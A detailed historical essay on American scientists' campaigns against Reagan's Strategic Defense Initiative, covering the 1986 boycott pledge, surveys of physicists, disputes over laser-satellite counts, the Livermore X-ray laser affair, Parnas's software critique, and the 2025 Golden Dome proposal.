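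By 13 May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, 6,500 in all. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that the organisers claimed majorities in 59 physics departments. Kogut told the Los Angeles Times that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, 1986). He later gave a total of nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates and more than 3,800 senior faculty, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, so recruitment had evidently slowed after May 1986.

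Much of the difference between published figures comes from their dates and from whether they include graduate students. The units also differ. The Crimson counted campuses, whereas Kogut's later figure of more than 110 referred to departments, including computer science and chemistry, so one university could appear several times. The 59 majorities were in "research departments" as the organisers defined them, and the 57 per cent is a share of the combined faculty of 20 leading departments, not of all American physicists.

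Petitions in Canada and Britain add to the confusion and should not be counted in the American totals. In Canada, 750 science and engineering faculty signed a national petition against space weapons. More than 500 British scientists, including 22 Fellows of the Royal Society, pledged to refuse SDI money, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

All the American figures come from the organisers, but they are specific enough that a department could have contradicted a false one. The pledge was almost certainly popular in leading physics departments. Engineers, who would do much of the work on SDI, were harder to recruit to the pledge, especially at Illinois. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members there had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

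### SDIO's reply

When the organisers announced their 6,500 signatures, Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact "whatsoever". He said the vast majority of signers worked in disciplines that were "not germane" to SDI. SDIO's spokesman, Colonel Leon DeLorme, added that the office dealing with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them.

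If DeLorme's figures were right, the boycott had no chance of depriving SDI of labour. SDIO had ten proposals for every one it could fund, and would still have had five for each if half the applicants had withdrawn. Some of the best applicants may have been missing, which a count of proposals would not show. But Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, noted that very little SDI research was basic research. Gronlund herself conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

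Ionson's claim about the signers' disciplines is harder to judge because he gave no breakdown. Many academic physicists worked on subjects with no use in missile defence. But Ionson had wanted universities involved partly for their prestige, and a Nobel laureate could withhold that prestige even if his field was irrelevant. Congress might well notice that most of Princeton's physicists had refused the money, whatever their specialties.

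Mermin had warned that SDIO would treat applications for money as support for the programme, and DeLorme's reply to critics did so by citing 3,000 applications. Some of the applicants may have needed a grant without believing in SDI.

In April 1986, two SDIO speakers failed to appear at an evening session of the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington. Worden explained that the session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". He presumably spoke for others in his office when he described the physicists as opponents.

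### The dispute over academic freedom

The boycott also divided people who were concerned about SDI's goals. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer and member of the Pugwash Council, shared the boycotters' concern. But in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, published in February 1987, he objected to scientists pressuring their colleagues about what research to do and whose money to accept.

Ruina argued that academics constantly judge one another's research and should do so on its merits. In his view, if they also judge which causes are just, even informal pressure harms the intellectual climate. In a department where three quarters of the senior physicists had signed the pledge, a young physicist who wanted SDI money might have felt such pressure without being threatened, because he would have known that those same people would soon decide whether to promote him.

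The boycott pledge urged others to join. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, recalled in Physics Today that some opponents of SDI there had first wanted to go further and ban it from the campus. He believed they dropped the idea because political tests for research would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. Ballantyne saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to work on SDI. Cornell instead required proposals to state that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

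The University of Michigan's governing board, the Regents, used academic freedom as an argument for the programme. In their *Regents' resolution* (1985), published under a heading that SDI research was "encouraged", they cited both open investigation and the university's duty to help defend the nation, while acknowledging that their scholars were divided. If Ruina was right that colleagues should not press one another over sponsorship, a governing board had even less right to do so, since it had more power over a career.

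In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Philip Siekevitz replied to Ruina that SDI money was itself the product of political pressure and that scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others so. He agreed with Ruina that organised resistance on campus harmed academic life, but he thought that an arms race ending in nuclear war would be far worse. His reply will persuade only readers who already think that SDI made nuclear war much more likely.

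Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, also opposed SDI but disliked the pledge. In his letter to Physics Today, he called it hypocritical because many signers worked in fields where they would never have sought SDI money. He thought their apparent self-denial was a pretext for telling other people what to do. Nicholas Zumbulyadis, of Rochester, New York, compared the boycotters to doctors refusing to study AIDS because a partial treatment might encourage risky behaviour. The comparison shows a weakness in dismissing partial defences out of hand, but it does not address the boycotters' main fear, since an AIDS treatment would not lead a rival government to build more missiles.

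Weissman and Kogut replied that many signers could have applied. Kogut was looking for money to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had been a consultant on infrared detectors, both useful for missile defence. They never claimed that most signers would otherwise have received SDI money, but argued that senior signers had risked irritating the agencies that funded them and that junior signers had drastically limited their choice of jobs. Elliott Lieb, a mathematical physicist at Princeton, also expected that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers.

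Two examples do not show how many signers gave something up. But signers could reasonably worry about their grants outside SDI, because Donald Hicks of the Pentagon had told senators that he did not want to fund outspoken opponents of the Pentagon's aims. Losing one of those grants for signing would have been a punishment, unlike going without SDI money.

### The Open Letter from the laboratories

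A pledge to refuse SDI money made little sense for scientists outside the universities. Staff at industrial and government laboratories usually had little control over where their money came from, and for some of them refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. So in March 1986 a group of 14 scientists and engineers began circulating a letter that contained no such pledge. Only current and former staff of these laboratories could sign it.

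In their *Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* of 19 June, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) complained that the administration had given a false impression of "virtually unanimous support" among scientists. They argued that making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that partial defences would escalate the arms race and endanger treaties. They also questioned whether a country facing strong economic competition could spare so many scientists and engineers. They urged Congress to limit SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research" while it compared the programme with other ways of strengthening national security.

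Pierre Hohenberg, a Bell Labs physicist who helped organise the letter, told Physics Today that the aim was to "hold SDI to what the Administration says it is—a research program". He also wanted to answer SDI officials who had described opponents as outside the scientific mainstream. The organisers promised signers not to claim anything about their views beyond what the letter said. UCS took no such precaution and had some trouble as a result.

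The sponsors were hard to portray as outsiders. J. Carson Mark led the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1973 and was in charge of designing new nuclear weapons there. Jack Kerrebrock was a senior NASA official under Reagan until 1983. Anderson received the National Medal of Science from Reagan in 1982.

According to the biographies sent out with their letter, Kerrebrock was serving on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and Mark was still a consultant at Los Alamos. Both therefore kept some official standing while they were organising public opposition to SDI. These positions don't show what happened to them afterwards, and a seat on an Air Force advisory board is only weak evidence of standing with the White House.

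A year later, the White House science adviser, William Graham, suggested that hearing more from industry would help "moderate" some of the positions scientists were taking on SDI. Fisher replied in *Feedback*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that 2,100 scientists and engineers from 81 industrial and government laboratories had already signed the Open Letter. The signatures show that doubts about SDI extended beyond campuses, but we cannot estimate what share of laboratory staff held them without knowing how many people received the Open Letter.

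### What surveys found

Petitions attract people who already agree with them, and professional societies were reluctant to speak for other scientists. Jay Orear, a physicist at Cornell, wanted the American Physical Society to declare the promise of an invincible shield a "scientific hoax". *APS and SDI* (1986), in Physics Today, reported that the society's Council voted in January 1986 to have a committee consider instead whether any statement was desirable. Three surveys of scientists in 1986 give a better idea of wider opinion, though their quality varies greatly.

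| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Response | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter D. Hart Research Associates, March 1986 | UCS | Physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory | 549 interviews, response rate not reported | 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction, against 29 per cent who did not |
| William Shurcliff, March–April 1986 | Shurcliff himself | All 1,505 Academy members listed as living in the United States | 530 replies, about 35 per cent | 461 against SDI, 20 for it |
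| Cornell Institute for Social and Economic Research | Not reported | 663 Academy members in relevant fields | Not reported | 78 per cent strongly doubted that SDI could meet two basic tests within 25 years |

The Hart survey is the most useful of the three. UCS had an interest in the answer, but it hired a professional polling firm, which drew a random sample and interviewed 549 physicists by telephone for about 25 minutes each. The margin of error from sampling alone is about four percentage points. An unknown number of people may have declined to take part, and the results could be further off if SDI supporters were more likely to refuse.

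The physicists agreed with the boycotters on the main technical question. Two thirds thought SDI probably could not protect the whole population, and they believed by 83 to 11 per cent that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures. They opposed deployment by 62 to 23 per cent. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI.

They disagreed with the boycotters on some points. They favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21 per cent, and opposed testing by only 49 to 43 per cent. More agreed than disagreed that a defence could probably protect hardened targets such as missile silos. UCS published these answers although they did not help its case, which is some reason to trust the rest of the survey.

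A physicist could consistently support government research on missile defence while refusing to do it himself. But the boycotters hoped Congress would stop supporting the programme, and few of their colleagues seem to have wanted to end all research on it. The Open Letter, with its request for research on an exploratory scale, came closest of the three campaigns to what most physicists told Hart.

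Shurcliff's survey is far less reliable. He was a retired Harvard physicist who had helped to defeat an American supersonic airliner with a similar poll 17 years earlier. In his cover letter, Shurcliff (1986) told Academy members that SDI was "doomed to failure" and that he meant to publicise the results. Nearly two thirds did not answer, and those who did may have been the ones who most agreed with him. The poll does show that 461 members, or 31 per cent of everyone he asked, were willing to go on record against SDI, but it does not establish the Academy's overall opinion.

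The Cornell institute surveyed Academy members. Of those who replied, 78 per cent strongly doubted that a defence could be "survivable and cost effective at the margin" within 25 years. Such a defence could withstand an attack on itself, and adding to it would cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. Both were SDIO's own goals, and they demanded less than a perfect shield. Sixty per cent of respondents also wanted to cut SDI's annual budget to $1.5 billion or less.

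Kogut wrote that 98 per cent of Academy members in relevant fields thought SDI could not protect the population if the Soviet Union tried to overwhelm the system. The figure probably comes from another question in the Cornell survey. If so, he should have said that it covers only the members who replied.

About 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on five resolutions, nearly twice the usual turnout for electing officers. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57 per cent backed a refusal to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy". This clear majority was well short of the near-unanimity that some campaigners suggested.

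Scientists who supported SDI also organised, on a smaller scale. The Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, whose acting chairman was the physicist Frederick Seitz, had about 90 members in May 1986. They included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and John Wheeler, one of the country's best-known theoretical physicists. By October a spokesman claimed that the vast majority of scientists were "either pro or neutral", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. The Hart survey contradicts this for physicists, but the committee's membership shows that some experts in nuclear weapons supported SDI.

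The public was more hopeful than the physicists. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll in January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans thought such a system could work, and 58 per cent still thought so that November. Reagan could therefore keep voters' support on the question even if he failed to convince physicists.

Martin Hoffert, a New York University scientist who spoke for the committee supporting SDI, complained in October 1986 that the issue had come down to "how liberal you are or how conservative you are". Hart's results suggest, however, that the physicists' opposition often did not come from dislike of Reagan. Only 28 per cent of the physicists called themselves Republicans, but 47 per cent approved of Reagan's general performance, and more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber.

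## Technical studies of missile defence and the disputes over them

Penzias had dismissed the UCS statement as polemic, but several critics of SDI also published calculations that a hostile expert could check line by line. If officials discounted petitions but respected careful work, they should have trusted these critics more than the people who signed. But the critics' best-known calculation did them more harm than good. In March 1984 UCS overstated the number of satellites a laser defence would need by a factor of 8 to 27, depending on whose later figure one accepts, and supporters of SDI used the mistake against the critics in general.

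### Counting the satellites

Laser satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of range of the Soviet missile fields. The number of satellites needed therefore depends on how many missiles the defence must destroy, how long a laser takes to destroy each one, how long the missiles' engines burn, and what share of the fleet is within range.

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, gave the clearest version of the calculation in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), a paper the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) commissioned. He worked it through for 1,400 Soviet missiles and a 20-megawatt chemical laser with a ten-metre mirror.

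1. **Seconds per missile.** Even a perfect laser beam spreads, by an angle of about 1.2 times the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror. With a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, Carter's beam would make a spot 1.3 metres wide at 4,000 kilometres and deliver about 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimetre. He assumed that 10 kilojoules per square centimetre would destroy a missile, which takes 6.6 seconds. At half the distance the spot has a quarter of the area, and the time falls to 1.7 seconds. He used 1.7 seconds as the average.
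2. **Seconds available.** Carter gave the missiles a burn time of 180 seconds, like the American MX, and allowed 30 seconds to confirm the attack and let them climb. In the remaining 150 seconds, one laser could destroy about 90 missiles.
3. **Lasers in range.** Dividing 1,400 missiles by 90 gives about 15 lasers.
4. **Satellites out of range.** To keep every missile field within 4,000 kilometres of a laser at all times, satellites had to occupy 32 positions in orbit. Only about three of the 32 would be near the Soviet Union at once, so each laser in range required about 10.7 in orbit. Carter called this the absentee ratio.

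Multiplying 15 by 10.7 gives 160 satellites. Carter warned readers not to attach significance to the precise number and showed how much it changed when he varied one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| 2,800 Soviet missiles | 320 |
| All 1,400 missiles in one region | 500 |
| Missiles six times harder to burn through | 960 |
| Fast-burning missiles | 800–1,600 |
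| Slow-burning missiles, like the Soviet SS-18 | 90 |
| A laser 100 times brighter | 20–30 |

Two competent people could reach estimates that differ by a factor of 50 without either making a mistake. Most of the changes that raise the estimate are steps the Soviet Union could take in response.

### What UCS got wrong

UCS's first figure, 2,400 satellites, came from a nine-member panel that included Garwin and Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos. The New York Review of Books printed extracts from the panel's report. The press had begun to discount UCS before anyone found the error. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* called the verdict "unsurprising" and reminded readers that UCS supported a nuclear freeze and had criticised nuclear power.

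The panel had placed all the Soviet missiles at one spot, although they were spread across some 5,000 miles. In Carter's terms, that mistake raises the absentee ratio by a factor of three, from 10.7 to 32. UCS's first correction lowered its estimate by the same factor, from 2,400 satellites to 800. The panel then realised that a satellite closer to its targets destroys them faster, and lowered the estimate to 300. Garwin's own analysis of December 1984 gave 162, nearly the same as Carter's. Analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory got about 90.

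The panel made a worse mistake in an appendix, where it estimated that a particle-beam weapon, which fires fast hydrogen atoms instead of light, would need a 40,000-ton accelerator. The right figure was about 25 tons, because the beam could be widened after it left a small accelerator.

UCS corrected both errors at a Senate hearing on 24 April 1984, five weeks after publishing them. Donald Kerr, the director of Los Alamos, which had a large stake in SDI, described the mistakes to the senators before Garwin spoke. He also said that UCS had "done a service to the country in raising these issues" and was right to focus on countermeasures and the vulnerability of satellites. His testimony is good evidence that a critic could be badly wrong in public and still keep some credibility with an expert on the other side.

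### Robert Jastrow's attack

Robert Jastrow, a Dartmouth physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was much less forgiving in "The War Against 'Star Wars'," published in *Commentary* in December 1984. The Reagan Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a folder from the files of White House aide Max Green, contains the article and the letters that answered it, so the dispute reached the president's staff.

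Jastrow had checked the satellite figure himself with a map of the northern hemisphere and a rotating sheet of celluloid, and found that about 200 satellites would be enough. He complained that UCS had never plainly told Congress that its corrections made the president's idea cheaper. He was largely right. Garwin wrote in his prepared testimony on the particle beam that the change would save "a great deal of weight". The stenographer omitted these words, but senators could not have learned from them that the estimated weight had fallen from 40,000 tons to 25. Months later the magazine *Science 84* was still referring to 2,400 laser stations.

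More broadly, he accused the UCS panel of bias, arguing that all the errors made SDI look costly and impractical. He did not accuse anyone of lying, but thought that the panel had expected SDI to fail and that physicists check an answer a little less carefully when they expect it. This plausibly explains how eminent people could publish a figure like 2,400. But Bethe, Garwin and four colleagues replied that they had also assumed lasers that never missed and switched targets instantly, and no growth in the Soviet missile force, all of which favoured SDI.

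They also thought Jastrow had picked the wrong test, because their case rested mainly on the vulnerability of satellites and the low cost of Soviet countermeasures. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues had argued in "Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense" (*Scientific American*, 1984) that the programme was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would set off a major expansion of the arms race. Correcting the number of satellites did not affect that argument much, unless the defence became so cheap that the Soviet Union could not afford to overwhelm it.

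The two sides argued about this in the March 1985 issue. Bethe and his colleagues supposed that the Soviet Union added 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles at one site for about $50 billion. They took a Livermore figure of 120 lasers for 1,400 missiles at one site and scaled it up for the extra missiles and the shorter time available: 120 × (3,000 ÷ 1,400) × (150 ÷ 40) = 964 satellites. At Jastrow's price of $1 billion each, these would cost the United States nearly $1 trillion.

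Jastrow answered that the Soviet Union would not put all its new missiles in one place, since this would spoil a surprise attack, and that it could not build such fast-burning missiles before the next century. He estimated that the 3,000 missiles would cost $400 billion to $1 trillion, and that the United States could respond with 88 satellites for about $100 billion. But 88 was the number needed against slower missiles that burned for 180 seconds, so he was comparing the cost of fast-burning missiles with the cost of a defence against slower ones.

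Jastrow's error favoured his own side, as those of UCS had, and a consistent version of his sum is less one-sided. He estimated that spreading the fast missiles across the Soviet Union would cut the number of satellites needed from 964 by a factor of about three. The remaining satellites, roughly 320, would cost $320 billion, which is a little less than his lowest price for the Soviet missiles and more than six times the UCS price. The dispute therefore depended on what a missile costs. Carter had put small missiles at $10 million to $15 million each. Jastrow started from the MX, whose $40 billion lifetime cost was spread over only 100 missiles, and this probably made each one look very expensive.

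### The square-root rule

Jastrow also relied on a rule from Los Alamos, where the physicist Gregory Canavan and others had calculated that the number of satellites needed rises only with the square root of the number of missiles. If the Soviet Union built four times as many missiles, the United States would need only twice as many satellites. Carter had assumed in his paper that the two numbers rise in direct proportion, which would require four times as many satellites.

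The rule holds under some conditions. If the missiles and the satellites are both spread over a wide area, doubling the fleet doubles the number of lasers and also brings each laser closer to its targets, so that it needs about half the time for each. The larger fleet can destroy four times as many missiles. The gain from being closer disappears if all the missiles are at one site, because the extra satellites are no closer to it on average. It also shrinks if the satellites orbit well above the missiles, as Carter pointed out, or if the laser needs a fixed time to turn from one target to the next. Garwin assumed three seconds for this, while SDIO was aiming for a tenth of a second.

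Livermore had calculated that 60 satellites could destroy 97 per cent of 1,400 missiles launched from the existing Soviet sites, and that 90 could do the same against 2,800. For the larger force, the square-root rule gives 85 satellites and direct proportion gives 120. Jastrow was therefore close to right about the existing sites, although his critics were right about a single site. Canavan and Hammond (1988) later considered smaller lasers in *Constellation Sizing For Modest Directed Energy Platforms*.

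Popular versions dropped these qualifications. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, in her column *The Politics of Some Scientists* from about 1986, credited Jastrow and Keyworth with exposing the "pseudo-science of the anti-SDI scientists". A pro-SDI paper in the files digitised by the Reagan Library (2025) cited Jastrow's testimony to a Senate subcommittee and put the cost of overwhelming a defence that was 80 per cent effective at $1.99 trillion, for 5,600 more missiles, when the Soviet economy produced about $1.5 trillion a year.

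### Secret evidence and the X-ray laser

Supporters of SDI also answered critics by citing classified discussions, which outsiders could not check. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, wrote to *Commentary* that the critics had lost the technical argument in secret meetings and then repeated their case in public, where secrecy rules kept their opponents from answering. His colleague Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, claimed in the same issue that Bethe had accepted Livermore's physics in a classified discussion in February 1983 and then changed his mind for political reasons.

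After two days at Livermore, Bethe was satisfied with the physics of its new weapon, the X-ray laser. But he still doubted that it could stop a Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union could design its missiles to avoid it.

The weapon was a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. Just before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would turn some of the bomb's X-rays into beams aimed at missiles. UCS argued that faster missiles would burn out inside the atmosphere, which X-rays could not penetrate. In his reply to the letters, Jastrow said that classified information about the beam's intensity refuted this objection. The Reagan Library folder shows that he and Wood put a lot of weight on this example.

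In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that the X-ray laser was "entering engineering phase". Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of Livermore's weapons work, thought this was false and wrote a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, forbade him to send it. Teller later promoted a much brighter version of the laser and suggested that one device the size of a desk might destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel stopped that too.

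The test results were also in doubt. George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, warned that the instruments might be recording the glow of reflectors heated by the bomb instead of a laser beam. When Los Alamos tried other instruments in August 1984, it found little or no sign of a laser. By the time Wood's letter appeared, people with full clearances already disagreed about the secret evidence. Later in 1985, two reviews concluded that the device was not working as Livermore had claimed and left it uncertain whether any test had produced a laser.

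In September 1985 Teller told a meeting at SDIO that Reagan had agreed to another $100 million for the project, and Abrahamson took the money from other programmes. Woodruff complained to Livermore's management that Teller and Wood had repeatedly made "optimistic, technically incorrect statements" to the country's highest policy-makers. He resigned his post on 19 October. The laboratory moved him to a windowless room that he called "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet government sent dissidents.

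Woodruff had signed no petition and made no public attack on SDI. Although he had the clearance, the responsibility and the data, he could not get a letter to the president's science adviser. His case counts against the idea that critics kept their standing by staying private. But his own director silenced him and he gave up the post himself, so the case doesn't show how the White House treated dissenters. The quarrel became public in 1987, and the project's budget fell sharply the next year.

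### The studies for Congress

Carter did have the access that Wood said the critics lacked. He wrote his OTA paper with "full access to classified information", and he thanked officials at Livermore, Los Alamos and the CIA for their help. He concluded that an unclassified paper could give a fully adequate picture, because the physics was well known and the weapons were too vaguely defined for secret details to matter.

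His conclusion was close to UCS's. He judged the chance of protecting the American population "so remote that it should not serve as the basis for public expectations". But he did not accept every argument against SDI. He thought polishing a missile to reflect laser light was probably a bad idea, because the launch would scratch it, and here he agreed with Jastrow against UCS. He also saw no fundamental reason why engineers could not build extremely bright chemical lasers, although the design he thought necessary was about ten million times brighter than the Air Force's airborne test laser.

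Defence contractors attacked the paper in the summer of 1984, and Los Alamos sent a 57-page critique. OTA asked three reviewers to judge the complaints: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate and adviser to Weinberger; William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. They found no substance in the complaints but gave no technical reasons. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos said that such an endorsement was worthless, and he had a point, because the laboratory's detailed objections deserved an answer.

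Some of the objections, however, were weak. For example, Jastrow repeated the complaint that Carter had demanded an absurd 280,000 interceptors to catch warheads near their targets. Carter had given that number only for a defence that let nothing through, to show how unrealistic such a goal was.

SDIO conceded little to Carter or UCS in public. Abrahamson backed Jastrow in a letter to *Commentary*, writing that the prospects for countering or overwhelming a defence seemed "less and less likely". SDI officials were more receptive to a study they had ordered themselves. A press report digitised by the Reagan Library (2025) describes the study, by an analyst named Cunningham, apparently the Livermore physicist whose satellite figures Jastrow had used. Cunningham found that the Soviet Union could make its new SS-24 missile burn faster and split its ten warheads between two platforms, which would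 leave SDI's weapons less time and more targets. The officials accepted his technical assumptions and disputed only how soon the Soviet Union could make the changes.

UCS and Carter had both warned about fast-burning missiles in 1984. SDIO seems to have accepted the point more readily from someone it had hired. Cunningham's work may also have been more detailed, so it is unclear how much the tie to SDIO mattered.

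OTA followed Carter's paper with a larger study in 1985, which was no more hopeful about protecting the population. Its 1988 report, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, was again based on classified information. Critics considered whether the defence could survive an attack on itself the most important question, but OTA and the Pentagon could not agree on an unclassified version of the chapters about such attacks, so OTA published the report without them.

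### David Parnas and the software

In 1985 SDIO appointed David Parnas to a panel on the computers that would manage a missile battle. Parnas was a leading software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and had no objection to military work. He resigned that June, sent SDIO eight short essays explaining why, and soon published them.

Parnas argued that programmers make large programs reliable by using them, finding the faults and repairing them. They could not do this for SDI because they would not know in advance what the Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, they could never test the system in a real nuclear attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a fault. The software would have to work the first time. He concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust it, though he did not claim that it was certain to fail. This mattered because Reagan had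 wanted the shield to replace nuclear missiles, and a president who could not trust it would not give them up.

The panel continued without Parnas and reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible, provided SDIO abandoned the tightly centralised designs it was then working on, which its contractors favoured, and built loosely connected groups of weapons that could fail separately. This partly answered Parnas, since smaller programs are easier to test and one fault need not disable everything, but it offered no way to rehearse a battle realistically.

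In January 1987, AIP's *SDI*, an article in *Physics Today*, reported that a panel of leading computer programmers had called it virtually impossible to produce software that would work reliably in its first battle. An SDI official said there might be no time to wake the president. OTA's 1988 report found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

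Parnas gave up his access to make his argument public. No official could plausibly call him ignorant of the programme or hostile to defence work in general. He reached a much larger audience than Woodruff, but SDIO did not follow his advice to stop.

### The Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society produced the most thorough study of the beam weapons. Its study group had 17 members under Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, a Nobel laureate, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Some members worked at military laboratories. SDIO briefed the group and gave it classified data. The government spent months reviewing the text for secrets before the society released it in April 1987.

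The group compared existing lasers and particle beams with what a defence would need, without considering whether SDI was wise. It concluded that, even under the best conditions, researchers would need at least a decade of intensive work before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective and survive attack. Chemical lasers, for example, needed at least 100 times more power at acceptable beam quality. The group estimated that the beam weapons would not be ready for SDIO's planned decision until 1997 at the earliest, several years late.

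SDIO acknowledged that the group had been objective and independent, but called its conclusions too pessimistic and did not change its schedule because of them. It still gave the group much more credence than Ionson had given the signers of the campus pledge, whose disciplines he had called irrelevant. The group had earned that credence through its access, relevant expertise and restraint about policy.

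Supporters outside SDIO criticised the study more harshly. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society, and Canavan said it contained technical errors and assumptions that made the weapons look harder to build than they were. According to AIP, Seitz, Jastrow and the oceanographer William Nierenberg had published a report for the George C. Marshall Institute in December 1986 that recommended deploying ground-based interceptors. They claimed that these could stop more than 90 per cent of 10,000 warheads by 1994, even among 100,000 decoys. Seitz therefore had a position to defend, as UCS did in opposing SDI, but this does not make his criticisms or UCS's arithmetic wrong.

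The society's Council had made the study easier to attack by issuing a statement, a day after the release, that opposed any early commitment to deploy SDI. The study group had not said this, but readers could easily mistake the Council's position for the study's. The study's technical finding supported the Council's advice on timing, though a physicist could accept the finding and still favour deploying the simpler interceptors.

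The study soon became part of the political argument. In 1987 Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* listed it among the "staggering body blows" to hopes for rapid progress. By then SDIO had changed its plans. After budget cuts in 1986, it had shelved the space-based lasers that UCS and Jastrow had argued over and turned towards ground-based lasers and interceptor rockets.

### From SDI to Golden Dome

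Interceptor rockets in orbit have the same problem to a greater degree. A rocket travels far more slowly than light, so it has to start much closer to its target, and an even larger share of the fleet is out of range. Barton, Falcone and colleagues found in 2003, in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, that the United States would need a thousand or more orbiting interceptors to be sure of reaching a single missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* makes the same point and supports it with a 2012 National Academies estimate of $300 billion for an "austere" system against a few North Korean missiles.

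In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, against attacks by Russia and China as well as by smaller powers. It includes interceptors in space. That May he promised that it would work almost perfectly, cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years.

The Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined a much easier task than SDI's, stopping a few North Korean missiles. It concluded that even this remained a daunting challenge and that most of the hard problems would probably stay unsolved for the 15 years it considered. It estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to counter ten solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession. A midcourse defence would still have to tell warheads from decoys, which SDIO had also failed to do.

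Supporters of Golden Dome can point to much cheaper launches, which Jastrow could not. SpaceX alone operates several thousand communications satellites, so a fleet of 2,400 is no longer absurd in itself. In May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office took the lower launch costs into account and cut its estimates for space-based interceptors against one or two North Korean missiles by a third or more, to between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Build Your Own Golden Dome* (2025), estimated that the whole system would cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion, depending on what it was supposed to stop.

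Cheap launches also do not change the number of interceptors needed for each missile added to an attack. By the Physical Society's figures, the United States would need roughly another 1,600 interceptors in orbit if North Korea added one missile to its salvo.

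## How Reagan's officials spoke of the scientists and treated them

Officials in the Reagan administration belittled the scientists who opposed SDI, and Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, said he would rather not fund them. But no critic is documented to have lost a grant or a clearance for opposing the programme. The critics had little access to the White House even before they opposed SDI. Reagan had settled on missile defence before any of them could object, and he had also kept most of his own government out of the decision.

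### Shultz's argument that scientists are laymen

In early 1985 Shultz told an audience of scientists that some of their most brilliant colleagues had been promoting political ideas that were "neither responsible nor particularly brilliant". Physics Today reported that he spoke softly and somewhat diffidently, but one of his aides said afterwards that the White House had approved the reproach. Shultz presumably meant earlier critics, such as the UCS panel of 1984, because the UCS advertisement and the campus boycott came later that spring.

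Shultz argued that "the core issues in dispute here are really not technical, but political and moral". Much of this is right. A government cannot use physics to decide whether to trust the Soviet Union, whether to keep the ABM Treaty or how much risk to run in escaping mutual assured destruction. Critics of SDI constantly argued about such questions. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate*, was making a political argument when he called SDI "a way of killing arms control" used by people who did not believe in dealing with the Soviets.

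But Reagan's moral case rested on a technical claim. He had asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, which is a reason to build a shield only if the shield would save lives. If Kendall was right that a determined enemy could penetrate any shield, Reagan was offering a choice that did not exist. Engineers also have to estimate whether an extra missile costs less than the extra defence needed to stop it, because the effect on the arms race depends on which is cheaper. Shultz predicted in the speech that a balance based on defensive technology and far fewer missiles would probably be the most stable of all, a political judgement that assumed the technology would work.

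Shultz set aside the question of whether SDI was feasible, arguing that research would settle it objectively, but in private he seems to have cared about it a good deal. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas recalls telling him in a 1985 briefing that the programme would take a long time and might not succeed. Shultz was dissatisfied, because he had apparently hoped for a "technological silver bullet".

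His next premise was that scientists are laymen in world politics, history, social policy and military doctrine. Penzias had refused to sign a petition against SDI for much the same reason, and the premise is true of most people who did sign one, but not of critics who had spent much of their careers on defence. Garwin and Drell had advised the government on weapons for decades. Harold Brown, a physicist who doubted that any shield could protect the population, had been President Carter's Secretary of Defense.

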